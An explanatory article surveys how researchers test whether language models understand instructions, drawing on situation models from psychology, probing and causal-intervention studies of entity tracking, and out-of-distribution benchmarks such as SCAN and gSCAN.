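# Measuring whether language models understand instructions: situation models, transfer and output correctness

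## What a test of instruction understanding can measure

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one piece after another. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, which gives a base model, and then usually train it further to respond to requests, which gives an instruction-tuned model. People direct instruction-tuned models with ordinary sentences. It is hard to tell whether a model understands those sentences, because it can answer correctly without using the instruction, or understand the instruction and still answer wrongly.

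Suppose someone gives a model a list of files, each with an owner and a date, and writes, "Sort these files by date, oldest first, but put Anna's at the top." Anyone can check the resulting list for output correctness, which means that the final answer or action satisfies the instruction, however the model produced it. But if Anna's files are the oldest, a model that ignored the second half of the sentence would return the same list. A careful tester would therefore also try a folder where Anna's files are the newest, or where the dates are in an unfamiliar format. Success there is evidence of transfer, which means applying an instruction correctly in a setting that differs from those the model saw in training or in a demonstration. A tester can also ask whether, between reading and answering, the model holds some internal record of which files are Anna's and what it has to do with them.

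### The situation and the task

The idea of an internal record of a described situation comes from the psychology of reading. Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought that comprehending a text meant building a mental copy of it and later retrieving that copy. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, trace the change of view to two books published in 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Van Dijk and Kintsch, as quoted by the psychologist Gernsbacher, defined a situation model as the reader's representation of the events, actions and persons a text is about. A situation model therefore represents the things, relations and events that a text describes rather than its wording.

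An experiment from 1972, which Zwaan and Radvansky retell, shows why psychologists wanted the concept of a situation model. John Bransford and his colleagues had people listen to sentences about three turtles, a floating log and a fish. Some heard that the turtles rested on the log and others that they rested beside it, and in both versions the fish swam beneath "them". In a later memory test, both groups met their sentence again with "them" changed to "it". People often accepted the altered sentence as the one they had heard if the turtles were on the log, but rarely if the turtles were beside it. A fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log, so the new pronoun still fits the same scene. When the turtles are beside the log, the fish need not be beneath it, so the new pronoun can describe a different scene. The listeners had evidently remembered the scene but not the pronoun.

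Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, distinguish the situation model from a shallower level, the textbase, which holds the meaning a text explicitly expresses. In their example of a lesson on the heart, a reader with only a correct textbase for two sentences about the valves could repeat them by rote and say that they were about valves, but could not work out how the heart functions without prior knowledge of where the chambers lie. Similarly, a model's neat paraphrase of an instruction does not show that the model has formed a situation model.

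Prior knowledge can also substitute for a situation model. Psychologists call the representation of a stereotyped situation, such as a typical restaurant visit, a schema, and Zwaan and Radvansky contrast it with the model of one particular visit. A language model that has learned from thousands of examples of file sorting could have an excellent schema for the task but no representation of the particular folder that contains Anna's files.

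The task representation, meaning whatever inside the language model encodes what the instruction asks it to do, is distinct from both of these. The situation model covers only what the text describes. Experimenters can vary the two separately, either by changing the request to "delete everything older than March" and keeping the folder, or by keeping the request and swapping the folder. For some instructions the two are harder to separate, because the text describes the procedure the reader must carry out. Arthur Glenberg and William Langston studied such texts in 1992, as Zwaan and Radvansky report. Their participants read descriptions of four-step procedures in which the two middle steps had to happen at the same time, although the sentences had to present them one after the other. Readers tended to remember the structure of the procedure when a picture showed the middle steps side by side,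 and the order of the sentences when it showed them in sequence.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what a person or system can do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). Tiredness, distraction or a short memory can impair performance without reducing competence, so one failure proves little about ability. Success can also mislead. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) note in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that language models can be "right for the wrong reason" when patterns learned from their training data happen to give the answer.

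Mahowald and colleagues also distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in real situations. Functional competence requires reasoning, world knowledge and keeping track of objects and events. Following an instruction requires both kinds of competence. A reply such as "Here are your files, with Anna's first" shows formal competence even when the list below it is in the wrong order.

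Competence without performance is well documented in people. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) used the name "goal neglect" for cases where a person disregards a task requirement they have understood and remember. It is extremely common after frontal lobe damage. It also appears in some healthy people, especially when a task is new, gives little feedback about errors and imposes several requirements at once. The person feels as though the requirement has slipped their mind.

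*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) later measured how often this happens in 88 adults, who learned two computer tasks with five rules each. Before each task, the experimenters asked participants how they would respond in every condition, then corrected any mistakes and asked again until all the answers were right. The trials then came every 2.3 seconds. The researchers counted a rule as neglected when a participant got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, and participants neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases, they could still describe the rule correctly at the end. Participants could therefore state about 18% of the rules (65% of 28%) before and after the task but hardly ever followed them during it.

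Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of a quarter is arbitrary. Earlier work by the same group suggests that the speed of the trials may not fully explain the neglect. Participants were more likely to neglect a given rule when the instructions contained more other rules, even when they knew that the coming trials would not involve those other rules. *Inattention and task switching performance* summarises Duncan's account, in which people assemble the facts and rules of a job into a task model, and when the model is crowded, its parts compete and some drop out.

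A test of language models needs separate scores for execution and for comprehension questions, which ask about the instruction itself. The answers to those questions can be right even when the execution fails. A long instruction tests more than comprehension, because its parts can also interfere with one another. If a model shows the same pattern of results, that alone does not show that it fails for a similar reason.

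### What each method can show

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector with information from the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer while it reads or writes a token.

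A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from those activations. For the folder, they would collect activations from many file lists, label each file as Anna's or not, and test whether the classifier can recover the labels on lists it wasn't trained on. If it can, the activations contain that information. A probe only tests whether the information is represented, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers dispute how far to trust a probe even on this question.

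de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, found a gap of this sort. They used 25 pairs of short stories. The two versions of a story were almost identical, but in one of them a late sentence contradicted something earlier, as when a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. Probes on the activations at the end of that sentence told the two versions apart about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. The best of the six models, Llama 3.1 70B, managed 6.47 against 4.61. A plain true-or-false question did not help.

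The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the probes learned from labelled stories and the prompted models did not. The probes also did much worse by the end of the story, and for the smaller models they came close to guessing. The information the probes detected may have faded before the model had to give its rating, or it may have stayed at the earlier sentence, where the model could still have used it. The models also reacted more strongly to events that clashed with a familiar setting, such as rain in a desert, than to characters who broke a trait that only the story had given them. Human readers show no such difference. The models' pattern resembles the distinction between a schema and a situation model. These are small and medium-sized open models, well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the method matters more here than the scores.

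To learn whether a model uses what it holds, researchers turn to causal interventions: they change activations or the flow of information inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, did this with pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". The last word decides whether "he" means Paul or George. The researchers ran a model on both sentences, took the vector for one word at one layer from the second run, and put it in the place of its counterpart in the first. They measured the result as an odds ratio:

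E = y(before) / y(after), where y = P(right name) / P(wrong name)

If the model favours Paul by 4 to 1 before the swap and George by 2 to 1 after it, then E is 4 divided by 0.5, or 8. An E of 1 means the swap did not change the odds.

Swapping the final word's vector in the early layers had a large effect on the answer. From about the ninth layer that effect began to fade, while swaps at the two names began to matter, which suggests that the information had moved. Two controls make the finding more convincing. Swaps between synonyms ("accessible" and "available") had no significant effect, and when grammar alone could determine what the pronoun referred to, as in "they weren't" versus "he wasn't", the information took a different and more direct path. The main weakness is the model, ALBERT, which is older and got both sentences right in only 31.5% of the pairs, compared with 94.1% for people.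 The layer-by-layer analysis covers only the pairs it got right. Yamakoshi and colleagues accordingly write that a model with the right pattern of answers behaves "as if it has a situation model", and they distinguish this from the stronger claim that its situation models resemble human ones.

Behavioural tests score what a model writes or does, without looking inside it. On ordinary items, they measure output correctness. The main way to measure transfer is an out-of-distribution test, a behavioural test whose items differ in a planned way from the training or example items. The change must break the shortcut, meaning the cue that yields right answers without the ability being tested. For example, giving Anna the newest files breaks the shortcut, but renaming her Maria leaves it intact. Mahowald and colleagues add that testers should vary tasks, prompts and scenarios and avoid relying on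 single examples. They also warn that scores mean little when the test items were in the training data, which outsiders often cannot check for closed models.

Behaviour can even provide evidence about representation. In the turtle experiment, Bransford's group inferred the situation model without neural data, from a pattern of errors that the wording could not explain.

### Eight possible results

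Each of the three questions can be answered yes or no independently of the others, so a full set of tests on one instruction has eight possible results. In the table, "represented" means that a probe or an intervention detected the task and the situation inside the model, "transferred" means that the model succeeded on folders of a changed kind, and "correct" means that its output was right on the usual kind of folder.

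| Represented | Transferred | Correct | One reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model holds the rule and applies it generally. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model has the rule, but on familiar folders a habit from training (plain date order) wins out. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The information is present, but the model reaches its usual answers by another route. |
| Yes | No | No | The model registers the rule and fails to act on it, much as people do in goal neglect. |
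| No | Yes | Yes | The model has the ability in a form that the probe missed. |
| No | Yes | No | The changed folders were easier, or the success was luck; the test needs repeating. |
| No | No | Yes | The model relied on a shortcut or a memorised answer. |
| No | No | No | The instruction did not register, or the task was beyond the model altogether. |

Each row can be interpreted in other ways. A "no" in the first column is the least certain entry, since a probe looks for one property in one place and may miss it because of the probe's own limitations. Real results are also seldom a clear yes or no, yet a probe accuracy of 80% or a rating difference of 0.02 points has to be classified as one or the other.

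Some researchers would say that a model understands instructions if it tracks what a text describes, carries a rule to new cases and gets the answer right. In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2020), McClelland, Hill and colleagues come close to this view. They define understanding a situation as constructing a representation of its objects, their relations and what results from them, even if the representation is incomplete or inaccurate. But they also require grounding, a connection between words and the world they refer to, which text alone cannot supply. They argue that language models were limited because they treated language as if it could stand alone, whereas people combine it with sight, other experience and memories of earlier situations. Another objection is that a system trained only to predict text can only be repeating memorised patterns.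 Keller and Eisenmann reject this as a misconception about what such training can produce. Experiments with folders, turtles and telephone calls can provide evidence of the three abilities, but they cannot settle whether those abilities count as understanding in a system that has never seen the things it reads about.

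## Potions, boxes and robot programs: looking for the described situation inside the model

To train a probe for a situation model, a researcher needs texts whose situations have one correct description, because the labels must be plainly right or wrong. Readers of a novel may disagree about who is angry with whom at the end of a chapter, so most researchers have used small worlds of beakers, boxes or grid squares. A short program can calculate the state of these worlds after every sentence to provide the labels.

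### Beakers and treasure chests

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) is an influential early study of this kind on two language models, BART and T5. Its first set of texts, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists what every beaker holds, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix. The second set comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. A player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks up keys, and the text records the player's commands and the game's replies. Many facts in these worlds follow from the text without being stated. For example, if a chest holds only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is empty.

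The researchers trained the models to predict how such texts continue. They then froze the models and trained a linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the activations and so can do little inference beyond what the model has done. To read the state of the first beaker, they averaged the vectors for the words that introduce it in the opening list. They got a vector for each candidate fact, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", by running it through the same model. The probe transformed the beaker's vector and picked the candidate whose vector best matched the result.

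With T5, the probe recovered the right contents for 75.5% of the beakers, and for all the beakers of a text at once in 14.3% of cases. By comparison, assuming that nothing ever changed would score 62.7% on single beakers, and the same kind of probe on a network with random, untrained weights scored 64.9%. In TextWorld, the T5 probe got 96.9% of the objects (or pairs of objects) right, compared with 81.8% for guessing the most common final state of each object. It got the complete state of the game right in 53.8% of cases.

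Li and colleagues then tested which words in the text carried the information. In Alchemy, a probe could recover a beaker's final state from the words that first introduced it, most accurately from the colour word, but barely from the words about other beakers. An early word's vector can include information about later events because the part of BART and T5 that processes the text works in both directions. The information was less local in TextWorld, where accuracy fell by only one to three points when the probe used mentions of a different object.

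They also tested the effect of editing the vectors. They wrote two texts with the same opening list, one ending with an instruction that emptied the first beaker and the other with an instruction that emptied the second. In the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's introduction with the corresponding vectors from the second text. If the vectors encode the situation, the edited set should represent both beakers as empty. The model then wrote a next instruction. After the swap, the share of instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART.

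The editing experiment is the most persuasive part of the study because it shows that the model's output depends on these vectors. But every edited beaker had simply been emptied, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors can represent contents that build up over several steps.

### One key, three boxes

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) sorted the Alchemy results by difficulty and found a more serious problem. In 62.7% of the cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had been full and was now empty, and a reader could tell it was empty from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what it had held. Only the remaining 12.4% required a reader to combine the opening list with later changes. The probe was right in 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the hard ones. *Efficient and Interpretable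 Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), which judged models on Alchemy by their predictions rather than with a probe, also reported results contrary to those of Li and colleagues.

The easy cases inflate a score. For example, suppose a text reads: "Box A contains the key and the map, Box B contains the apple, and Box C contains the bell. Move the key from Box A to Box B. Remove the apple from Box B."

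| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key, map | apple | bell |
| After the key moves | map | apple, key | bell |
| After the apple goes | map | key | bell |
| Answer copied from the opening | key, map (wrong) | apple (wrong) | bell (right) |

A model that copied the opening description would get one of the three boxes right. With seven boxes and a single move, it would get five right without tracking anything. Box B is the best test here because its correct answer depends on two later sentences and includes nothing that was in the box at the start.

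Kim and Schuster built their own test on this principle. Each scenario has seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each, and twelve operations that put, remove or move objects. A program draws the objects at random from 100 everyday nouns, so a model cannot rely on knowing where such things usually end up. No operation empties a box outright, because that would let a reader forget what came before. After each operation the model has to complete a sentence of the form "Box 3 contains", and its answer is correct only if it names all the objects in the box and no others. Most importantly, Kim and Schuster separated the results for boxes whose contents had changed from those for boxes that still matched the opening description, so a model could not score on the first set by copying that description. They also compared each model with a baseline that picked objects at random from the clauses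 that mentioned the box.

Of the models that Kim and Schuster tried with two worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-3.5 tracked changes. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), did not. They pointed to computer code, which made up a large part of GPT-3.5's training data, as the difference. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, directly on the task. It learned to track objects and kept some of that ability when the scenarios had more operations or used mostly different words.

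*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) repeated the box test on open models and again found that training on code helped. It also found that smaller models often ignored the required format or left some boxes out. These errors lower a model's score for output correctness even if it has tracked every object.

### Short stories and human readers

People would find the box test hard too, and most would want pen and paper to track seven numbered boxes over a dozen operations. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore wrote a test closer to ordinary reading for *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), and gave it to 48 people as well as to models. In a typical story, a woman tidying her room puts a postcard in a box, notices a scarf in a basket, moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts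 the watch in the box. The simplest stories had one object in one place. The hardest stories given to people had three objects and interleaved moves, and the models also got stories with four objects.

Half the questions were explicit and asked for the object's final location. The other half were implicit. For these, people chose between two options, while for the models the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, in which the woman takes the object from either the right place or a wrong one. The implicit version suits base models, which have not been trained to answer questions.

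People correctly answered 75.3% of the explicit questions and 79.3% of the implicit ones. Their accuracy on the explicit questions fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the hardest. Longer stories were also more complicated, so the researchers varied how recently the story had mentioned the object in question. This made no significant difference. The number of things to keep track of seems to have limited people more than how far back the relevant sentence was.

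In the Pythia family of open models, accuracy on the implicit questions rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Earlier box tests had put the threshold at 7 billion parameters or more, with heavy training on code. Two models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes at any level. Pythia's training data also contain some code, so the results don't rule out that code helps.

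Drożdż and Heilbron checked whether the models had relied on familiar pairings, such as letters and drawers. They replaced the objects with invented words like "pothlard" and with absurd choices like a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three points of the original, although the models assigned far lower probabilities to the new stories.

That control does not remove every shortcut. In the example stories, the last sentence that mentions an object also names the place where it ends up, so a model could copy the last container in that sentence without representing the room. The box test is stricter on this point because its questions are about what a container holds, and the answer may be spread over several sentences. The comparison with people also favours the models somewhat, because people had 40 seconds to read and 15 to respond, while a model has every word of the story available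 when it answers. But the researchers dropped participants who scored below 50% on a task, which raises the human average.

In the OLMo 2 family, instruction tuning raised scores on the explicit questions by up to 52.4 points. It did not improve the implicit scores, and for the smallest model it lowered them from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models evidently represented the objects' locations before they could report them in answer to a question.

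### Does the probe do the work?

Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it is open to an objection that does not apply to behavioural tests. Even if the activations preserved only the words of the text, a powerful probe might learn during its own training to work out the contents of each beaker from those words. Its high score would then be evidence about the probe rather than the language model.

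Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. Then they made up a control task with the same 45 labels. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a label at random and attached it to every occurrence of that word, so that "dog" might always count as category 17. No rule of English connects the words with these labels, so a probe can only learn them one by one. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

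selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network could memorise almost any set of labels, so its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real task barely changed.

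Selectivity can also change conclusions about a model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe that memorises.

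*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property and low selectivity as inconclusive. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this use of selectivity. It introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on a random control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The control task assumes that random labels are unrelated to the activations, but each label depends on the identity of the word, which activations usually contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) develops an alternative method, which measures how compactly one can encode the labels with the help of the activations. This method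 accounts for the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy, and the paper reports that it requires less tuning of the probe.

Control tasks have since become common in work on changing states. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, trained control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences. On a task that requires tracking whether a number is odd or even, the control probes stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, while the real ones exceeded 99.9%. Li and colleagues had likewise compared their probes with probes aimed at the wrong object. The gap was wide in Alchemy but only the one to three points noted above in TextWorld. They concluded that the model encodes an object's state roughly in the words that mention the object, to a degree that depends on the data and the model. A sceptic could call the small gap in TextWorld low selectivity.

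High selectivity does not rule out the weakness that Kim and Schuster found. The opening contents of a beaker are in the activations and random labels are not, so a probe that read only the opening contents would easily pass the control task. Researchers have to control separately for the probe's capacity and for shortcuts in the texts. They need both controls for probes that compare a model's reading with its answering and for probes in robot policies, too.

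### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe on well-chosen texts shows only that information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers need a causal intervention, such as the one Li and colleagues made on the beakers.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a case where a vector contained information that the model did not use. They worked with Kim and Schuster's boxes, mainly on CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code. After a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could detect the removal in the vector for "jar" and, more accurately, in the vector for the box number. The researchers then erased the information that the probe had relied on, one layer at a time. The jar returned to the model's answer when they erased this information at "jar" in the early layers,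 but not when they erased it at the box number, so the model relied on the vector where the probe had been less accurate.

If the model attaches the mark "removed" to the object and ignores the box, it should drop the object from every box. Kim and Schuster's scenarios could not reveal this mistake because each object occurs only once, so Tang and colleagues wrote new texts. In one set, two boxes each held a pill and an instruction removed the pill from one of them. When asked about the other box, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the pill in 56% of cases, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 27%. In another set, an instruction removed an object and a later one put it into a different box. CodeLlama-13B failed to list it there in 62% of cases, but Llama 3.1 70B in only 1%. When the researchers erased the mark in the pill examples that the models had got wrong, each model listed the pill in nearly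 three-quarters of them.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the models keep a running record of all the boxes. At the last word before the answer, they used one set of probes to predict the location of every object mentioned in the text. Accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. A second set, which predicted only whether an object was in the box the question was about, reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. The researchers conclude that the models gather what they need once they reach the question, rather than updating a picture of the whole scene sentence by sentence.

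This is evidence against a situation model in the usual psychological sense, though the model does have a limited form of one, since it assembles the contents of one box. A probe of a single vector might also miss a record spread over many words. This is less likely because the researchers also tried the other words of the question, the full stop before it and the sentences describing each operation, and found no such record. BART and T5 also differ from CodeLlama in that they can revise the vector for an early word in light of later ones, while CodeLlama processes text strictly from left to right.

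Interventions have weaknesses too. A model may store the same information in several forms, so removing one form may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* warns in its full title that ablating (deleting) a single direction in the activations "is not a necessity test". A failed erasure, like the one at the box number, is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, like the one at "jar".

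### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, took a different approach to the question of whether the interpretation happens in the probe or in the model. They trained a model from scratch, so they knew all of its training data, which consisted of programs for Karel, a robot in a teaching language from the 1970s. Karel moves on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers, and in this version has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

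The training set had 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the five grids that the program would turn them into. The text left out the intermediate grids produced after each command. The model, with 350 million parameters, was trained only to predict the next piece of text. For the test, it received pairs of grids from 10,000 new problems and had to write one program per problem that turned each starting grid into its partner. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs worked.

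While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard executed it command by command and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. They trained probes to read these three facts from the model's activations and scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2%, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. During the second half of training, the probes' scores and the share of working programs rose closely together.

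These results alone do not show whether the model or the probe interprets the commands. The activations might hold only a list of the commands so far, which the probe learns to carry out. Hewitt and Liang's control task cannot test this, because its random labels would remove the regular relationship between commands and positions that such a probe would use. Jin and Rinard instead gave the commands new meanings. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Under the normal meanings, it ends up one square to the east, facing east. If "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings, it ends up one square to the west, facing west. In a more drastic version, all five commands changed meaning. "Turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left, so the same program would leave it one square to the north, facing west.

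The researchers kept the original programs and activations, calculated where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to read those states. If the activations held only a list of commands, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old probe had learned the normal ones. If the model had represented the robot's real position, the new probe would have to translate from it and should do worse. These are the scores for the robot's current state, in per cent:

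| Probe | Normal meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the swapped meanings, and the drops were statistically significant in most comparisons. Early in training, when the model kept writing the same few programs, the probes scored well under both the normal and the swapped meanings, as would be expected if the probes were doing the interpreting at that stage. They began to do better with the normal meanings only as the model learned to write working programs.

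For a probe with two hidden layers, swapping left and right lowered the score by 1.7 points from 82.3, so a strong probe can evidently do much of the interpreting itself. Changing all the meanings caused larger drops, but four of the five commands then turn the robot. The resulting paths are very different from the originals and may be harder or easier to read for reasons unrelated to the model. The swap is the fairer comparison because it mostly produces mirror images of the original paths. Its result supports the claim that the model represents something of the robot's real state, but how much is uncertain.

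In what Jin and Rinard call an intervention, they changed the labels for the probe and left the model's activations alone. The study therefore shows that information is present but gives little evidence about whether the model uses it to choose the next command. The world is also tiny, and the programs have no loops or conditions, so each command changes the grid once. Training on half a million examples of one such language strongly favors learning its rules. The experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on ordinary text does the same with an unfamiliar instruction. It does refute the general claim that a system trained only to predict text cannot represent anything beyond the text's form.

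### A contradiction or merely a surprise

Stories are closer to ordinary language, but they make it harder to tell what a probe has detected. The probes of de Langis and colleagues distinguished contradictory stories from coherent ones about 80% of the time at the critical sentence. But a contradiction, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger, is also surprising, and the probes might have detected the surprise instead. The models did assign a lower probability to the contradictory sentences.

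To separate the two, the researchers used a third version of the stories, which psychologists had devised for human readers. In it, Mary still appears to be a strict vegetarian, but the text explains that her friend Joan had overheard a conversation about someone else and wrongly assumed it was about Mary. The cheeseburger is still unexpected, but it no longer contradicts anything. A reader with a good situation model should easily tell these explained stories from the contradictory ones. The probes' accuracy on this task was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model, where guessing gives 50%. The two largest models reached 64% and 62%. On the original comparison, probes on the same six models had scored between 80% and 92%.

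De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may respond to learned expectations about stories instead of building a situation model. The data only partly fit this account. If the probes were detecting surprise, they should have separated the explained stories from the ordinary coherent ones, which give no reason to expect Mary to avoid meat. They failed at this too, with accuracies between 43% and 54%. The probes had only a few dozen stories to learn from, which may have been too few for them to classify the explained versions. Still, the result means that the earlier 80% is no longer good evidence that the models had represented a contradiction.

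Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested only behaviour in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, and found other kinds of gaps. In one of their stories, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The researchers compared the probabilities that OLMo 2 13B, an open model, gave to different endings of a sentence. The model did well at identifying where the wine was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. It could not reliably identify who had put the wine in the garage, and tended to favour Marta. When the sentence began "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the garage, although she had put the wine in the fridge herself.

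Rivière and colleagues describe the model's situation models as partially coherent. The model got the locations right but mixed up the people, including facts a reader would need to work out what each person knows. A test of locations alone, like most of the box and story experiments, would not have detected these errors.

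## New command combinations and blocked roads: testing transfer

A model that tracks where the wine is may still be unable to apply a familiar instruction in a new setting. The best-known out-of-distribution test of this ability is SCAN, a small language of movement commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*.

### "Jump twice"

SCAN has 13 words and six actions. A network reads a command such as "jump twice" and has to write the matching actions, here JUMP JUMP. The words combine by fixed rules, for example:

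translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

translate(x after y) = translate(y) translate(x)

"Left" puts a left turn before the action, so "jump left twice" becomes LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP, and "walk after jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP WALK. The grammar allows 20,910 commands, and each has exactly one correct translation.

Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on part of these commands and nothing else. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The best network for each division scored as follows:

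| Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only on its own | 1.2% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, when training stopped at 22 | 20.8% |

In the random split, the training commands included nearly every part of a test command in other combinations, so the networks could succeed by rearranging the parts. Networks trained on only 4% of the commands reached about 93% accuracy. In the "jump" split, training presented "jump" by itself about 10,000 times, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, but never "jump" with another word.

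A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can carry out "jump twice" straight away. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks had not extracted rules that apply to any verb. The networks' internal vectors fit this conclusion, since those for "run" and "look" were similar (0.73, where 1 means they point in the same direction), but the closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15.

### Length and missing evidence

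The training commands also gave the networks no evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk" and "run". "Turn left" was easier because the networks had already produced the left-turn action for many other commands, such as "walk left". To see how much this mattered, Lake and Baroni added a few combined "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy rose to 38.3% with eight of these commands and to 88.4% with 32. The missing evidence therefore explains part of the failure, but a learner with a general rule for "twice" should have needed far fewer examples.

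When Lake and Baroni forced the networks to write exactly the right number of actions for the long commands, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so much of the problem was that the networks stopped at the wrong point. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that the length split also tests an unfamiliar pattern. A command such as "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, which is too long for the training set, so no training command contained that pattern, but about 80% of the test commands did.

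Even the success with "turn left" came with odd errors. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined another command to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". Someone who knew what the words meant would be unlikely to make this pattern of errors.

The experiments show that these networks lacked general rules for combining commands. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because the network only turns one string of symbols into another, and SCAN has no situation for it to represent. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) trained transformers, the newer type of network behind current language models,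 directly on SCAN. The transformers did well on the random split but still failed on longer commands and new patterns.

### A small circle on a grid

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) added a situation to the commands. In this version, gSCAN, an agent stands on a grid of coloured shapes. The right actions for "walk to the small circle" depend on where the circles are and on their relative sizes.

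Their network carried out 97.7% of the commands in a random split. It succeeded on only 35% when "the small circle" referred to one that had always been the large circle or the only circle in training. It never succeeded when the target lay to the south-west, a direction held back from training. But it succeeded on 92.5% of commands to push a heavy object of a kind it had only pulled before. Heavy objects need two pushes per square, so the network had evidently carried over something about weight.

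Ruis and colleagues also tested the adverb "cautiously", which requires the agent to look both ways before every step. After one training example the network scored 0%, which is unsurprising because a single example doesn't establish which part of the behaviour the word refers to. After 50 examples it still scored under 5%, which is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge.

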